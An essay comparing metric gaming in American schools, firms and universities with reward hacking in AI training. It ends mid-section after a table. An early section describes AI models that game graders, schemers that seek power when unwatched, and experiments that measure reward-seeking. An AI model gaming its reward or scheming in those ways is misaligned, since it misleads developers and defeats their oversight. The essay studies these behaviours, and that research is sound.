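# Metric-chasing in schools, firms and bureaucracies, and what it suggests about AI training

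## What the comparison asks, and the terms it needs

Schools, hospitals, firms and government offices judge much of their work by metrics such as test scores, waiting times, sales counts and ratings from a superior. A metric is a number or rating that stands in for something harder to observe, such as how much a pupil has learned. People judged by a metric can often improve it without serving the purpose behind it, and economists, sociologists and management scholars have written about this for at least half a century. More recently, AI researchers have raised a similar concern about AI models, because developers train these models by scoring what they produce.

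Suppose two mathematics teachers each raise their class's average by ten points. One spent the year teaching more algebra. The other noticed from old papers that the examiner kept setting the same six kinds of question and gave marks for certain stock phrases, and drilled the class on those. The two teachers look equally good on the score sheet. Then the examination board appoints a new examiner, who sets unfamiliar questions. The first class keeps its gain, and the second loses most of it.

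The second teacher's own motives are harder to know. She may have stopped caring whether anyone learns algebra, or she may care as much as ever and have judged, perhaps rightly, that her pupils needed the marks more. Developers face a similar uncertainty about a high-scoring AI model, because the score doesn't show whether the model was aiming at the task or at the score. Evidence about people can bear on that question only if we distinguish what someone did, what the behavior depended on, and what the person wanted, which everyday talk of "gaming the system" fails to do.

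### Campbell, Goodhart and Kerr

The best-known statement of the problem comes from a 1976 paper by the American psychologist Donald Campbell on the evaluation of social programmes. He wrote that the more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more pressure people will put on it, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Campbell's law, as people now call it, contains two claims, that pressure corrupts the indicator and that it corrupts the process being measured. His example of police clearance rates (the share of crimes that a force solves) illustrates both. Officers under pressure to raise the rate could make it misleading by leaving a citizen's complaint off the books until they had solved the case. The sociologist Jerome Skolnick had also found that justice itself suffered, because a burglar could earn a lighter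 sentence by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, including, Skolnick believed, some that he hadn't committed.

Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal. His law holds that the more a measure is used to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it. He observed that people around Chicago distrusted the vote count but trusted the census, even though the vote count had elaborate safeguards and the census had few. He thought this was because votes had always decided jobs, money and power, while the census had until recently decided very little.

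Goodhart's law is a year older and began as a remark about monetary policy. The British economist Charles Goodhart held that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, points out that the regularity may have been genuine but depended on the institutions of the period that produced the data. The wording most people know, that a measure which becomes a target stops being a good measure, comes from Marilyn Strathern's article on the auditing of British universities, *'Improving ratings'* (1997).

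In 1975 the management scholar Steven Kerr described the employer's side of the problem as the folly of rewarding A while hoping for B. His updated version, *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995), describes an insurer that judged the accuracy of its payments by returned cheques and letters of complaint. Customers complained when the firm paid too little but not when it paid too much, so new clerks soon learned the rule "When in doubt, pay it out!" *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B* (Boettger and Greer, 1994) argues that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, and that an apparently inconsistent reward can be a sensible way to do so. A gap between the reward and the stated hope is therefore not proof that somebody made a mistake.

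### Training by score

Developers build a language model in stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict how a piece of text continues. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* describes the model at this stage as something like a very sophisticated autocomplete. Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. The model attempts a task, such as fixing a faulty program, and a grader, which may be a set of automatic tests or a second model, gives the attempt a numerical score called the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights (the numerical settings that determine its output) to strengthen the tendencies behind high-scoring attempts and weaken those behind low-scoring ones. Developers repeat this over many attempts.

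*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) uses the example of an AI that picks up rubbish. If grabbing nearby rubbish brings high reward, training strengthens whatever circuitry led to the grabbing. The reward usually depends on what the model did, not why it did it, and the paper's argument about motives starts from there.

Take a coding model whose reward depends on how many tests its program passes, and suppose that one test contains a mistake, so that a correct program fails it. At least three quite different models would all write a program that passes the mistaken test:

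- A selection-seeker has a motive aimed at being rewarded, reinforced or deployed (put to use). Alex Mallen calls such models "fitness-seekers". The best-known member of the family is the reward-seeker, which aims at reward or at the grader's approval, and it passes the mistaken test because passing pays.
- A schemer has some further, long-term goal and seeks selection only as a means to it. It passes the test because a low score might lead training to weaken the very tendencies that serve its goal.
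- A patchwork of habits, or "kludge" in the AI literature, contains many local tendencies that together score well, though none of them aims at the score. One of these might be a habit of writing a special exception for any test that keeps failing.

The three submit the same program and receive the same reward, so the developers cannot tell from the scores which one they have trained. The model they wanted, which writes correct code and lets the mistaken test fail, scores lower than all three. If the grader had no errors, the intended model would score as well as the others, and the developers still could not tell the models apart by their scores.

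These differences start to matter when the evaluator is absent or mistaken. Mallen and Shlegeris expect a schemer in deployment to try to gain power, since power is useful for almost any long-term goal. They think a selection-seeker is somewhat likely to keep following the selection pressures around it, which would make it easier to control, though not safe. Whether a patchwork behaves much as it did in training depends on its pieces. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that a reward-seeker with no grader in view has lost the incentive that kept its conduct in line with its developers' wishes.

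This argument identifies the motives that would score best, but training may not find them. Mallen and Shlegeris note that many current models probably finish reinforcement learning without ever trying some of the tricks that would have earned reward, and that their behaviour stays closer to what they learned in pretraining. They compare selection pressure to evidence that shifts a prior estimate without overriding it. In *Fitness-Seekers*, a later Redwood Research essay, Mallen adds that real models are unlikely to have motives as clear-cut as these idealised types. Some researchers go further and deny that trained models come to want reward at all.

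### Gaming, evaluator orientation and motive

Gaming means raising the metric in ways that do not serve its purpose. When an AI model does this, scoring well in a way its developers did not intend, it is usually called reward hacking. Gaming describes conduct, so the teacher who drilled stock phrases gamed the exam whatever her reasons were.

Evaluator orientation is the extent to which a person or model acts on beliefs about what the evaluator wants, so that their conduct changes when those beliefs change. Evaluator orientation and gaming can each occur without the other. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a companion post by Højmark's team, gives the example of a model that has picked up a narrow habit of marking difficult tests to be skipped. It hacks the reward without reasoning about how the reward works. A teacher who drills past papers because her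 own teachers did is in much the same position.

The reverse case is easier to miss, because nothing looks wrong. The teacher who spent the year on algebra might have done so only because she expected the examiner to check for it. If the new examiner announced that half the marks would go to neat handwriting, she would switch to teaching handwriting, while a colleague who cared about algebra would keep teaching at least some algebra. Kerr grants that some employees care about doing their job well without any formal reward, and says that in such cases the rewarder "is only a fortunate bystander". An employer can't easily tell from the results alone whether its rewards caused the good work.

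Attributing a selection-seeking motive is a still stronger claim, because it concerns what somebody ultimately wants, and evaluator orientation doesn't establish it. A teacher may study the examiner closely for the sake of pupils who need the grade to get into university, and an official may follow a superior's preferences because they believe the superior has the right to decide. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for models. Their measure doesn't separate a reward-seeker, which values the grader's approval for itself, from a schemer, which pursues approval to protect some other objective. Both adjust to the grader in the same way under observation, so both can show strong evaluator orientation, and telling them apart takes another kind of evidence.

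### Three routes to the metric, and a test

One of Kerr's examples contains a figure that can be explained in many ways. In Broward County, Florida, three court-appointed experts examined any elderly or disabled person whose competence was in question. A psychiatrist earned $325 for finding the person incapacitated and $125 for finding them competent. Of the 598 proceedings the county began and completed in 1993, 570 (about 95 percent) ended in a verdict of incapacity.

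Kerr attributes this to incentives. People look for what brings a reward and then "seek to do (or at least pretend to do)" it. On that reading, the psychiatrists knew the fees and shaded their judgments accordingly. But selection could produce the same total without anyone shading their judgment. Psychiatrists who honestly find most people competent might decide that $125 isn't worth the trip and drop out, leaving those who honestly don't. A third possibility is internalization, in which people come to value the metric for itself. After some years, a psychiatrist might come to see a finding of incapacity as the mark of a careful examination, and would keep making such findings even for a flat fee. It is also possible that families only brought clear cases to court. The 95 percent figure is compatible with all of these explanations, alone or combined.

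Selection is perhaps the least intuitive of the routes, because it can separate a metric from its purpose when nobody responds to the metric at all. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, give the simplest model:

M = G + noise

Here M is the score and G is the quality the evaluator cares about. An employer who promotes the people with the highest M selects for lucky noise as well as quality, so the people promoted will on average be worse than their scores suggest. If quality and noise are independent and follow bell curves of equal width, noise accounts on average for half of a candidate's lead over the mean score. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact metric. They put cases where agents with their own goals influence the metric in a separate category, which includes Campbell's law.

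In a trained model, one route can lead to another. Reinforcement learning is a selection process, since it strengthens whichever tendencies scored well. The worry is that it may strengthen a tendency to respond to incentives, producing a reward-seeker that keeps looking for reward in situations training never covered. Internalization has a rough counterpart too. Mallen and Shlegeris suggest that a schemer that only pursues reward throughout training might lose the unused machinery for pursuing anything else and become a reward-seeker. They offer this as one consideration among several, and others, such as the large number of long-term goals that would lead a model to scheme, point the other way.

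In each of these cases, we can ask whether conduct would have changed if the evaluator had wanted something else. In Broward County, equalising or reversing the fees would test this. If incentive was at work, verdicts should shift as soon as the psychiatrists learn of the new fees. If selection was at work, each psychiatrist should carry on as before, and the totals should move only as different people join and leave. If internalization was at work, the old pattern should outlast the old fees, at least for a while. How fast conduct changes, and in whom, is therefore evidence about which route produced it.

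The test can mislead when the evaluator's wishes are good evidence about the purpose of the work. An employee who changes course because the manager has explained what customers need is not chasing a metric. The test therefore needs cases where the evaluator's wishes conflict with the purpose, and Højmark and colleagues build this conflict into their experiments. They train one copy of a model on invented documents saying that the grader prefers one style of code and the user prefers the opposite, and a second copy on documents that reverse the two preferences. If they changed only the belief about the grader, the model might infer that users wanted the same style and adopt it to please them. Among other things, they found that a late version of OpenAI's o3 model without safety training broke a promise of honesty far more often when it had learned that the grader favoured finishing the task.

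An independent measure is a second measure of the same purpose that carries no reward, and it helps show whether a gain is real. The new exam was one, and it showed that the second class's marks did not reflect a real gain. It did not show whether either teacher was oriented to the examiner, which would only become clear from what she taught the following year. Some measures are also more independent than others. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a teacher who trains general test-taking skill, which affects scores on two different tests at once, so a second test is a weak check if the same tricks work on it.

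Researchers can run the changed-evaluator test on a model deliberately, by giving two copies of it different beliefs. People can't be copied, so the evidence about them has to come mostly from occasions when an exam changed, a bonus ended or a reviewer's identity came to light. Other things have usually changed at the same time.

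## Test scores as targets for American schools

American schools are a good place to study metric-chasing because pupils often take two tests in the same subject, only one of which has consequences for their teachers. The other can serve as an independent measure. Researchers have used such pairs of tests, along with answer sheets, earnings records and randomised trials, to estimate how much of a rise in scores came from learning.

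### What schools and teachers had at stake

*Educational Measurement* (2026), a handbook on testing, recounts that states increasingly used tests to hold schools to account from the 1980s onward. Kentucky paid rewards to schools whose scores rose and could take over schools whose scores fell or kept failing to rise, according to *Kentucky's Assessment Program* by FairTest, a group critical of standardised testing. California offered up to $25,000 to teachers in schools with large gains. In some other states, entire staffs had to reapply for their jobs after years of very poor results, according to NBER's *Do Incentives Cause Teachers to Cheat?* (2003).

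The No Child Left Behind Act, which Congress passed in 2001, extended this pressure to the whole country. AEI's *Grading the No Child Left Behind Waivers* calls it the first mandatory national accountability structure. States had to test pupils in reading and mathematics every year in grades three to eight, and every pupil was supposed to be "proficient" by 2013–14. A school that kept missing its targets had to let pupils transfer, then pay for tutoring, and could eventually lose its staff or management. These penalties applied to schools, not directly to individual teachers, and each state chose its own test and pass mark.

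The Act also required states to identify "persistently dangerous" schools. Frederick Hess, in Education Next's *Education Reforms Should Obey Campbell's Law*, writes that reported violence then fell nearly to zero in hundreds of districts because many schools had stopped reporting it. This is an opinion piece, but the pattern he describes closely resembles Campbell's example of police clearance rates.

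### Ten hours of a teacher's time

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) opens with the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the narrow skills on the exam. In the standard economic models of the time, a worker had only one task, so a larger reward could only increase effort on it. Holmstrom and Milgrom gave the worker several tasks, some of them hard to measure, and in their model a reward for one task also draws effort away from the others.

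Suppose a teacher has 10 hours to divide between two activities. An hour of drill on old exam questions adds 3 points to the class's score and nothing to its learning. An hour of general teaching adds 2 points to both. If she spends all 10 hours on general teaching, score and learning each rise by 20 points. If the school pays her by the score alone and she cares about nothing else, she drills for all 10 hours, and the score rises by 30 points while learning doesn't rise at all.

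Most teachers presumably care about learning as well as scores. Let α be what a teacher gains from each point on the score, and v what each point of learning is worth to her. An hour of drill is worth 3α to her and an hour of general teaching 2α + 2v, so she switches to drill once α is more than twice v. Even a teacher who cares a good deal about learning will switch if the reward for scores is large enough.

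The total collapse of learning also depends on the tenth hour of drill raising scores as much as the first, which is unlikely. Suppose instead that the first hour adds 3 points and each further hour adds 0.3 less than the one before. The fifth hour would add only 1.8 points, less than an hour of general teaching, so even a teacher who cared only about the score would stop drilling after four hours. A reward may also persuade her to work longer. If she works five extra hours, they all go to general teaching, and learning ends up slightly higher than without the reward.

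| Situation | Hours of drill | Hours of general teaching | Score | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pay | 0 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Paid by score, constant returns | 10 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Paid by score, diminishing returns to drill | 4 | 6 | 22.2 | 12 |
| The same, with five extra hours | 4 | 11 | 32.2 | 22 |

With the extra hours, the score rises by 12.2 points and learning by 2. The score makes the reform look about six times as successful as it was, though some of the gain is real.

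In the simplest version of the general model, pay is αx + β, where x is the measured result, α the reward rate and β a fixed wage. The worker chooses the efforts that maximise expected pay minus the cost of effort. Luck also affects the measured result, so a worker who dislikes risk needs compensation of ½rα²σ², where r is the strength of that dislike and σ² the variance of the luck. Doubling the reward rate therefore quadruples this compensation.

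Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best contract can be a fixed wage, even where good objective measures exist and workers respond strongly to incentives. The harder it is to measure a teacher's other work, the weaker the reward for the measurable part should be. They also recommend splitting jobs by how measurable the work is. If one teacher taught basic skills and another taught higher-order thinking, a bonus for teaching basic skills couldn't draw time away from higher-order thinking. It is unclear whether teaching can be divided so neatly, and a fixed wage only works if teachers do their jobs reasonably well without being paid by results.

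### Kentucky's second set of scores

If teachers shift toward drill, scores on the test that counts should rise faster than scores on a test that doesn't. Researchers call the difference score inflation, the part of a gain that doesn't reflect better mastery of the subject. Much of it comes from teaching to the test, which ranges from spending more time on tested topics, often a good idea, to rehearsing the exact format of the questions.

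Kentucky introduced its state test, KIRIS, in 1992. In RAND's 1998 report *The Validity of Gains in Scores*, Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron examined how much of the large gains on KIRIS reflected real improvement. They compared it with the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test that samples pupils in each state and carries no consequences for their teachers. Between 1992 and 1996, fourth-graders' mathematics scores rose by about 0.61 standard deviations on KIRIS and 0.17 on NAEP. (The standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread. A gain of 0.61 would lift a pupil from the 50th percentile of the original scores to about the 73rd, and a gain of 0.17 to about the 57th.) Eighth-graders' scores rose by 0.52 on KIRIS and 0.13 on NAEP. Fourth-grade reading scores rose by about three-quarters of a standard deviation on KIRIS between 1992 and 1994, but didn't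 rise at all on NAEP. High-school scores also rose on KIRIS without any real corresponding rise on the ACT, a college admissions test.

In *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)*, Koretz, Barron and colleagues (1996) surveyed Kentucky teachers, who attributed their schools' early gains much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to improved knowledge or skills. Reviewers advising the state's lawmakers later wrote that they would be "uncomfortable giving schools rewards and sanctions" unless the state changed the system (Education Week, 1998).

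Kentucky's fourth-graders did later improve on the independent test, scoring higher on NAEP reading in 1998 than in 1994. Critics wondered whether the state had simply excluded more pupils with disabilities from the sample. *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant* (Hoff, 1999) reports that a researcher then compared the excluded pupils with similar pupils who had taken the state's own reading test, and concluded that the gain was as large as originally reported.

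Scores can rise more on one test than on another even without inflation. In *Teachers’ Responses to High-Stakes Testing and the Validity of Gains*, Koretz and Hamilton (2003) point out that two tests are built to support different conclusions, so even a meaningful gain on one will carry over only partly to the other. They consider the simple comparison useful only when the gap is very large, which a fourfold difference probably is.

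The most recent estimates suggest that the typical gap is much smaller than Kentucky's. *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) estimates that state scores outpaced NAEP scores by about 0.05 standard deviations every two years, based on 628 pairs of trends between 2009 and 2024, excluding the pandemic interval from 2019 to 2022. Earlier studies had found about 0.08, for four states in the 1990s and for 26 states between 2003 and 2005. States whose own scores rose more also tended to gain more on NAEP, with a correlation of about 0.5 to 0.9, depending on the period and the error assumed in the state figures. Gains on state tests therefore seem to reflect real learning but overstate it. Not all of the gap comes from gaming, since the two kinds of test cover somewhat different material.

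### Pupils near the pass mark

Teachers can also divert effort from one pupil to another. Under No Child Left Behind, a school's rating depended on how many pupils passed. If the pass mark was 40, a school benefited from raising one pupil's score from 39 to 41 but not from raising another's from 15 to 35.

In *Left Behind by Design* (2010), Derek Neal and Diane Whitmore Schanzenbach looked for evidence that Chicago schools were responding to the incentive to concentrate on pupils near the proficiency line. They compared fifth-graders who took the Illinois state test in 2002, when federal law had just attached consequences to it, with fifth-graders who took it a year earlier, when little depended on it. They used each pupil's third-grade scores to predict how that pupil would have done without the new stakes. Pupils in the middle of the range scored about a tenth of a standard deviation higher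 than predicted, but those in the bottom fifth showed no clear benefit. Chicago's own 1996 accountability policy had produced a similar pattern, and which pupils gained seemed to depend on where the standard was set. Bellwether's history of school accountability (2020) lists this incentive among the unintended consequences of these systems, along with an overemphasis on low-level test-taking skills.

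The middle-scoring pupils in Neal and Schanzenbach's study may well have learned more. But the pass mark distorted the choice of whom to help, and a school's average score could rise without revealing that.

### Changed answers in Chicago and Atlanta

Some teachers raised scores by cheating. In 1989 a ninth-grade teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, was caught giving her geography classes the answers to a statewide test, a case that Holmstrom and Milgrom mention in a footnote. Isolated cases like this are little evidence of how common cheating is. In *Rotten Apples* (2003), Jacob and Levitt tried to measure it in Chicago using every answer that pupils in the third to seventh grades gave on the city's multiple-choice test between 1993 and 2000.

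They looked for two signs. The first was a class whose scores jumped one year and then stalled or fell the next, since altered answers teach nobody anything. They ranked each class's gain against all the others in that subject and year and computed

(rank of this year's gain)² + (1 − rank of next year's gain)²

A class at the 95th percentile one year and the 10th the next gets 1.71. A class that makes the same jump but is average the next year, as might happen with an excellent teacher, gets 1.15. The second sign was a suspicious pattern of answers, such as fifteen weak pupils all giving the same correct answers to the last five questions, which were the hardest. In ordinary classrooms the two signs were largely unrelated. But among classes with the most suspicious answers, a far larger share had a jump followed by a stall than the trend in the rest of the data predicted. Jacob and Levitt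 attributed the excess to cheating.

They estimated that serious cheating occurred in at least 4 to 5 percent of classrooms each year. The estimate is a minimum because their method misses a lot of cheating. When they altered answer sheets themselves, changing three answers for a quarter of a class, the method detected the changes only 4 percent of the time.

In 2002 the city let them check the method by retesting 117 classrooms under supervision a few weeks after the official test. The table gives average gains since the previous spring, in the test's units.

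| Classrooms | Reading, official test | Reading, retest | Mathematics, official test | Mathematics, retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected of cheating, large gains | 28.8 | 12.6 | 30.0 | 19.3 |
| Suspected of cheating, ordinary gains | 16.6 | 7.8 | 17.3 | 6.8 |
| Large gains, normal answers | 20.6 | 21.1 | 28.8 | 25.5 |
| All Chicago classrooms | 14.3 | not retested | 16.9 | not retested |

The suspected classes with large gains fell back to roughly the city average, while classes with large gains and normal answers kept nearly all of their improvement. In the suspected classes with ordinary gains, pupils had made only about half a normal year's progress, and the altered answers had hidden the shortfall.

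Teachers also cheated more where they had stronger incentives to do so. In 1996 Chicago began putting schools on probation if fewer than 15 percent of pupils reached national norms in reading, and soon afterwards began holding back pupils who scored too low. In classes one standard deviation below average, the likelihood of cheating on a given test rose from a base of 1.1 percent by 0.43 percentage points with the first policy and about 0.65 with the second. Above-average classes, which were at little risk from either policy, showed no significant change. Teachers who cheated were less likely to alter the answer sheets of pupils whose scores didn't count toward the official results. Teachers who supervised their own pupils' exam were about 50 percent more likely to cheat.

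*Source of Lake Wobegon* argues that lax test security, rather than high stakes, inflates scores. The finding about teachers who supervised their own pupils fits that argument, and Jacob and Levitt agree that proper safeguards could greatly reduce this form of cheating at fairly low cost. But lax security alone doesn't easily explain why cheating rose after 1996 mainly in the classes that the new policies threatened. It explains even less of the inflation in Kentucky, where teachers attributed score gains to practice and familiarity.

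The largest known case was in Atlanta. In 2011 investigators appointed by Georgia's governor reported cheating in 44 of the 56 schools they examined and named 178 educators, 82 of whom confessed. A jury convicted 11 former employees of racketeering in 2015. Atlanta was not a typical district, because its leaders had set their own score targets on top of the federal ones and pressed principals hard to meet them. But the case shows that cheating can become organised, and an estimate built up from separate classrooms might understate cheating of that kind.

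### Gains that held up on other measures

Score inflation and real learning can occur together, as in the example of the teacher who works five extra hours. Several studies have found both, or mainly real learning.

In *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Student Achievement* (2011), Thomas Dee and Brian Jacob used NAEP scores to evaluate the law. It took effect in every state at once, so there was no untreated group. But some states had already attached consequences to test scores in the 1990s, so the law changed less for them. Dee and Jacob compared how far NAEP scores in these states and in the others departed from their earlier trends. They estimated that by 2007 the law had raised fourth-grade mathematics scores by about 0.23 standard deviations, with some improvement in eighth-grade mathematics too, especially among low-achieving pupils. They found no effect on fourth-grade reading.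 Teachers had almost nothing to gain from NAEP results, so drill aimed at the state test probably doesn't explain the mathematics gain, though drill on skills common to both tests could account for part of it.

RAND researchers disagreed publicly about whether Texas's test score gains in the 1990s were real. One team celebrated the state's progress on NAEP. A second team's report, *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, examined whether gains on the state test accurately reflected achievement. Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* describes how the second team found "soaring" scores on the state test but only small gains on NAEP, similar to those nationwide.

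In *School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings* (2016), David Deming, Sarah Cohodes and colleagues later avoided relying on a particular test by following Texas pupils into adulthood. Texas raised the pass rate that a school needed to avoid a "Low-Performing" rating from 25 percent in 1995 to 50 percent in 2000, so the same school could be safe one year and at risk a few years later. The researchers compared pupils who attended the same school in different years. Those whose school was at risk of the low rating scored higher in tenth grade, were more likely to finish a four-year college degree, and earned about 1 percent more at age 25. Drill in exam technique alone seems unlikely to have produced all these gains.

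The same study also found that schools with a chance of the higher "Recognized" rating tended to move low-scoring pupils into special education, where their scores didn't count. Those pupils later completed less college and earned less. The state's accountability system therefore helped pupils in some schools and harmed pupils in others, depending on which threshold a school was near and how it could most easily reach it.

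Two randomised trials outside the United States tested the multitask question more directly. *Teacher Performance Pay* (2011), by Karthik Muralidharan and Venkatesh Sundararaman, reports a trial in 300 government primary schools in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. A hundred schools offered bonuses for each teacher's own results, a hundred offered bonuses for the school's results, and a hundred offered none. The average bonus was about 3 percent of a year's pay. After two years, pupils in the bonus schools were ahead of those in the other schools by 0.27 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.17 in language. They did better on both routine questions and unfamiliar ones designed to need real understanding. They also did better in science and social studies, which earned no bonuses and which the opponents of incentive pay cited by Holmstrom and Milgrom would have expected to suffer.

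Paul Glewwe, Nauman Ilias and Michael Kremer got a much less encouraging result in Kenya (*Teacher Incentives*, 2010). They randomly chose 50 of 100 primary schools to receive prizes, worth roughly 20 to 40 percent of a month's salary per teacher, for good results on government exams. Scores rose on those exams but not on a separate exam with no prizes attached, and the gains faded after the programme ended. Teachers held more exam-preparation sessions, but they came to school no more often and set no more homework.

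The test is a likelier explanation for the difference than the size of the reward or teachers' attendance. Where a good share of the questions were unfamiliar and needed understanding, coaching on old papers would have raised scores less than teaching the subject. The rewards were similar in size, since 3 percent of a year's pay is about 36 percent of a month's. Teachers didn't start turning up more often in either trial, and the Indian teachers also reported extra classes and practice tests. But pupils' starting points and the alternatives open to teachers also differed, and two trials can't separate these influences.

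### What the teachers wanted

This evidence shows much more about what teachers did than about what they valued. Teachers diverted effort in most of these settings, often without breaking any rule, and outright cheating was rarer, at least in Chicago. A teacher could do either without wanting high scores for their own sake. In the ten-hour example, a teacher who switches from general teaching to drill shows that she values the reward for a point of score more than twice as much as a point of learning. She may still care about learning exactly as much as she did before the school introduced the bonus.

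The details from Chicago also fit incentive better than internalization. Teachers altered fewer answer sheets from pupils left out of the official results, though a teacher who had come to value high scores for their own sake would have had some reason to alter those too. Selection can't be ruled out, because Jacob and Levitt had no records that followed individual teachers from year to year. But Chicago didn't close and restaff any elementary school on probation during the period, so wholesale replacement of teachers didn't cause the rise.

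Even a teacher who cheated may have been trying to help the pupils. Rachel Aviv's *New Yorker* article *Wrong Answer* (2014) follows Damany Lewis, a mathematics teacher in Atlanta who helped change test answers. Lewis said he feared that the district would otherwise close his school and scatter its pupils. He gave this account after he was caught, when he had reason to describe himself kindly. His stated motive is still coherent, and no one could tell from an altered answer sheet whether a teacher was trying to keep a school open or earn a bonus.

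If teachers kept working toward an old test after it stopped counting, with nothing to gain, that would show they had internalized it. The Kenyan trial comes closest to checking this, since the gains faded after the prizes ended, but it measured pupils' scores, not what their teachers had come to care about.

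## Students who study the examiner

Students have a more direct reason than their teachers to study how an exam works, because the mark goes on their own record. In *Up to the mark*, Miller and Parlett (1974) looked at how far students at the University of Edinburgh did this. The best-known part of their study concerns 30 final-year law students preparing for the exams that would decide their degrees.

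### Cue-seekers, cue-conscious and cue-deaf

Miller and Parlett interviewed the students, gave them questionnaires, observed them and read documents. They then sorted the students by how they dealt with "cues", meaning hints from staff about what the exam would cover and what the examiners cared about. Five students were "cue-seekers", who went to see staff to find out what interested the staff and what was likely to come up. Eleven were "cue-conscious", and noticed hints without seeking them out. The other 14 were "cue-deaf" and simply worked hard. One cue-seeker described looking for recurring themes in old papers, after which "you excise a good bit of the course immediately". A cue-deaf student said "I will try to revise everything".

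The cue-seekers focused on the examiner, much like the AI models that reason about their graders during training. If a different professor had set the exam, the students would presumably have gone to see that professor and revised other topics.

Gibbs and Simpson (2005), in *Conditions Under Which Assessment Supports Students' Learning*, quote exam results showing that cue-conscious students tended to get upper second-class degrees and cue-deaf students tended to get lower seconds, one class below. Gibbs and Simpson quote no result for the cue-seekers, but they say that Miller and Parlett could predict "with great accuracy" who would do well.

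These results might mean that the exam rewarded attention to the examiner, but there are at least two other explanations. A law lecturer's hint that a topic matters may be good advice about law as well as about the exam, so the cue-conscious students may have learned more of the law worth knowing. Or the stronger students may have found hints easier to pick up, because a passing remark about a court ruling means little to someone who hasn't followed the course. A second exam, set by examiners the students didn't know, would help separate these explanations, because the cue-conscious students should lose their lead if they owed it to knowing their own examiners.

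The sample is also small. Even if the 30 students had been drawn at random from a larger population, a 95 percent confidence interval for the share of cue-seekers would run from about 7 to 34 percent. Joughin (2010), in *The hidden curriculum revisited*, points out that they all came from one class of 34 at a highly selective university, where staff and students were in close contact. Most students in a lecture course of 300 can't drop in on the professor. Joughin adds that nobody had replicated the study, and that people often cite it as evidence that students tend to be cue-seekers or cue-conscious when the largest group was cue-deaf. That criticism is a little harsh, since the other two groups together made up 16 of the 30. The study is good evidence that students differ in how closely they attend to the examiner, but it can't show how common each type is or how much that attention helps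 them.

### A campus organised around grades

The sociologists Howard Becker, Blanche Geer and Everett Hughes observed undergraduates at the University of Kansas between 1959 and 1961. Their book *Making the Grade* (1968) describes a "GPA perspective" that the students shared, named after the grade point average, which combines a student's grades into a single number. Students as a group treated grades as the main thing of value that the university had to give, and only a small minority valued learning for its own sake.

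In *Making the Grade Revisited*, Becker attributes this to the students' lack of power. Students had no say in what they had to take, what work they had to do or how it was judged, because faculty and administrators decided all of it. The same students behaved differently where they had more power. They negotiated with the authorities in student government and the student newspaper, and they ran their friendships largely as they liked. Becker also argues that coursework typically punishes students who follow their own interests at the expense of the assigned work. A student who spends a month on one fascinating question and neglects the other five topics will probably get a worse grade than one who skims all six.

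If Becker is right, the GPA perspective should weaken where teachers have less control. His examples include music students, who choose their teachers and help set the goals of their lessons, and students at a commercial language school, who face no test until they go abroad and try to make themselves understood. He offers these as illustrations, without measurements, and people who pay for music lessons probably care more about music than the average undergraduate cares about a required course.

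Joughin notes that the Kansas study's method assumed a fairly homogeneous group acting collectively, so it was unlikely to pick up the differences that Miller and Parlett later found. The Kansas researchers denied that grades were students' only motive, and they didn't expect every campus to resemble Kansas. A follow-up study, *The Price of the “GPA Perspective”* (Rabow and Hernandez, 1988), suggests that students who worry a lot about their GPA pursue good grades at the expense of deeper, more critical learning.

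Changing the assessment changes what students do, though not always as teachers hope. Gibbs and Simpson describe an engineering course at Strathclyde University where the lecturers became too busy to mark the weekly problem sheets. The students stopped doing the problems, and their exam marks fell. The lecturers then required students to assess each other's sheets from time to time, without counting the results toward the course, and exam marks rose well above their original level. The students evidently needed a reason to do the problems, but it didn't have to be a mark. Joughin is more pessimistic about changing the exam by itself. He concludes in his review that a badly designed assessment can push students into shallow study, but a better one may not be enough to get them to study more deeply.

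### Butler's experiment with comments and grades

Butler (1988), in *Enhancing and Undermining Intrinsic Motivation*, tested how grades affect pupils' interest in a task. She randomly assigned 12 classes of Israeli fifth- and sixth-graders to receive comments, grades or both, and analysed the results of 132 pupils, half from the top quarter of their class and half from the bottom. Each session had a word puzzle and a test of inventiveness. For the inventiveness test in the first and last sessions, pupils thought of as many different and unusual uses for something as they could.

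The pupils expected no feedback in the first session. Two days later they got their work back with a grade, a comment or both, and did new tasks for which they expected the same kind of feedback. Grades showed how pupils had done relative to their class, while comments named one thing a pupil had done fairly well and one to improve, such as thinking of more unusual uses. Three hours later the pupils received feedback on the new tasks and did a final set, which the experimenters told them nobody would evaluate.

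The final session matters most here. Flink, Boggiano and Barrett (1990) explain that researchers measure interest after the pressure has gone because a pupil who avoids a hard task while grades are at stake may only be protecting the grade. The table gives average interest on a seven-point scale, and average scores on the uses test in the first and last sessions, when the tasks were equally difficult.

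| Feedback | School achievement | Interest, first session | Interest, feedback expected | Interest, no feedback expected | Uses score, first session | Uses score, last session |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comments | High | 6.0 | 6.3 | 6.6 | 19.4 | 25.0 |
| Comments | Low | 6.1 | 6.2 | 6.5 | 10.3 | 14.3 |
| Grades | High | 6.4 | 5.6 | 4.5 | 19.7 | 14.9 |
| Grades | Low | 6.3 | 3.5 | 4.4 | 10.3 | 8.5 |
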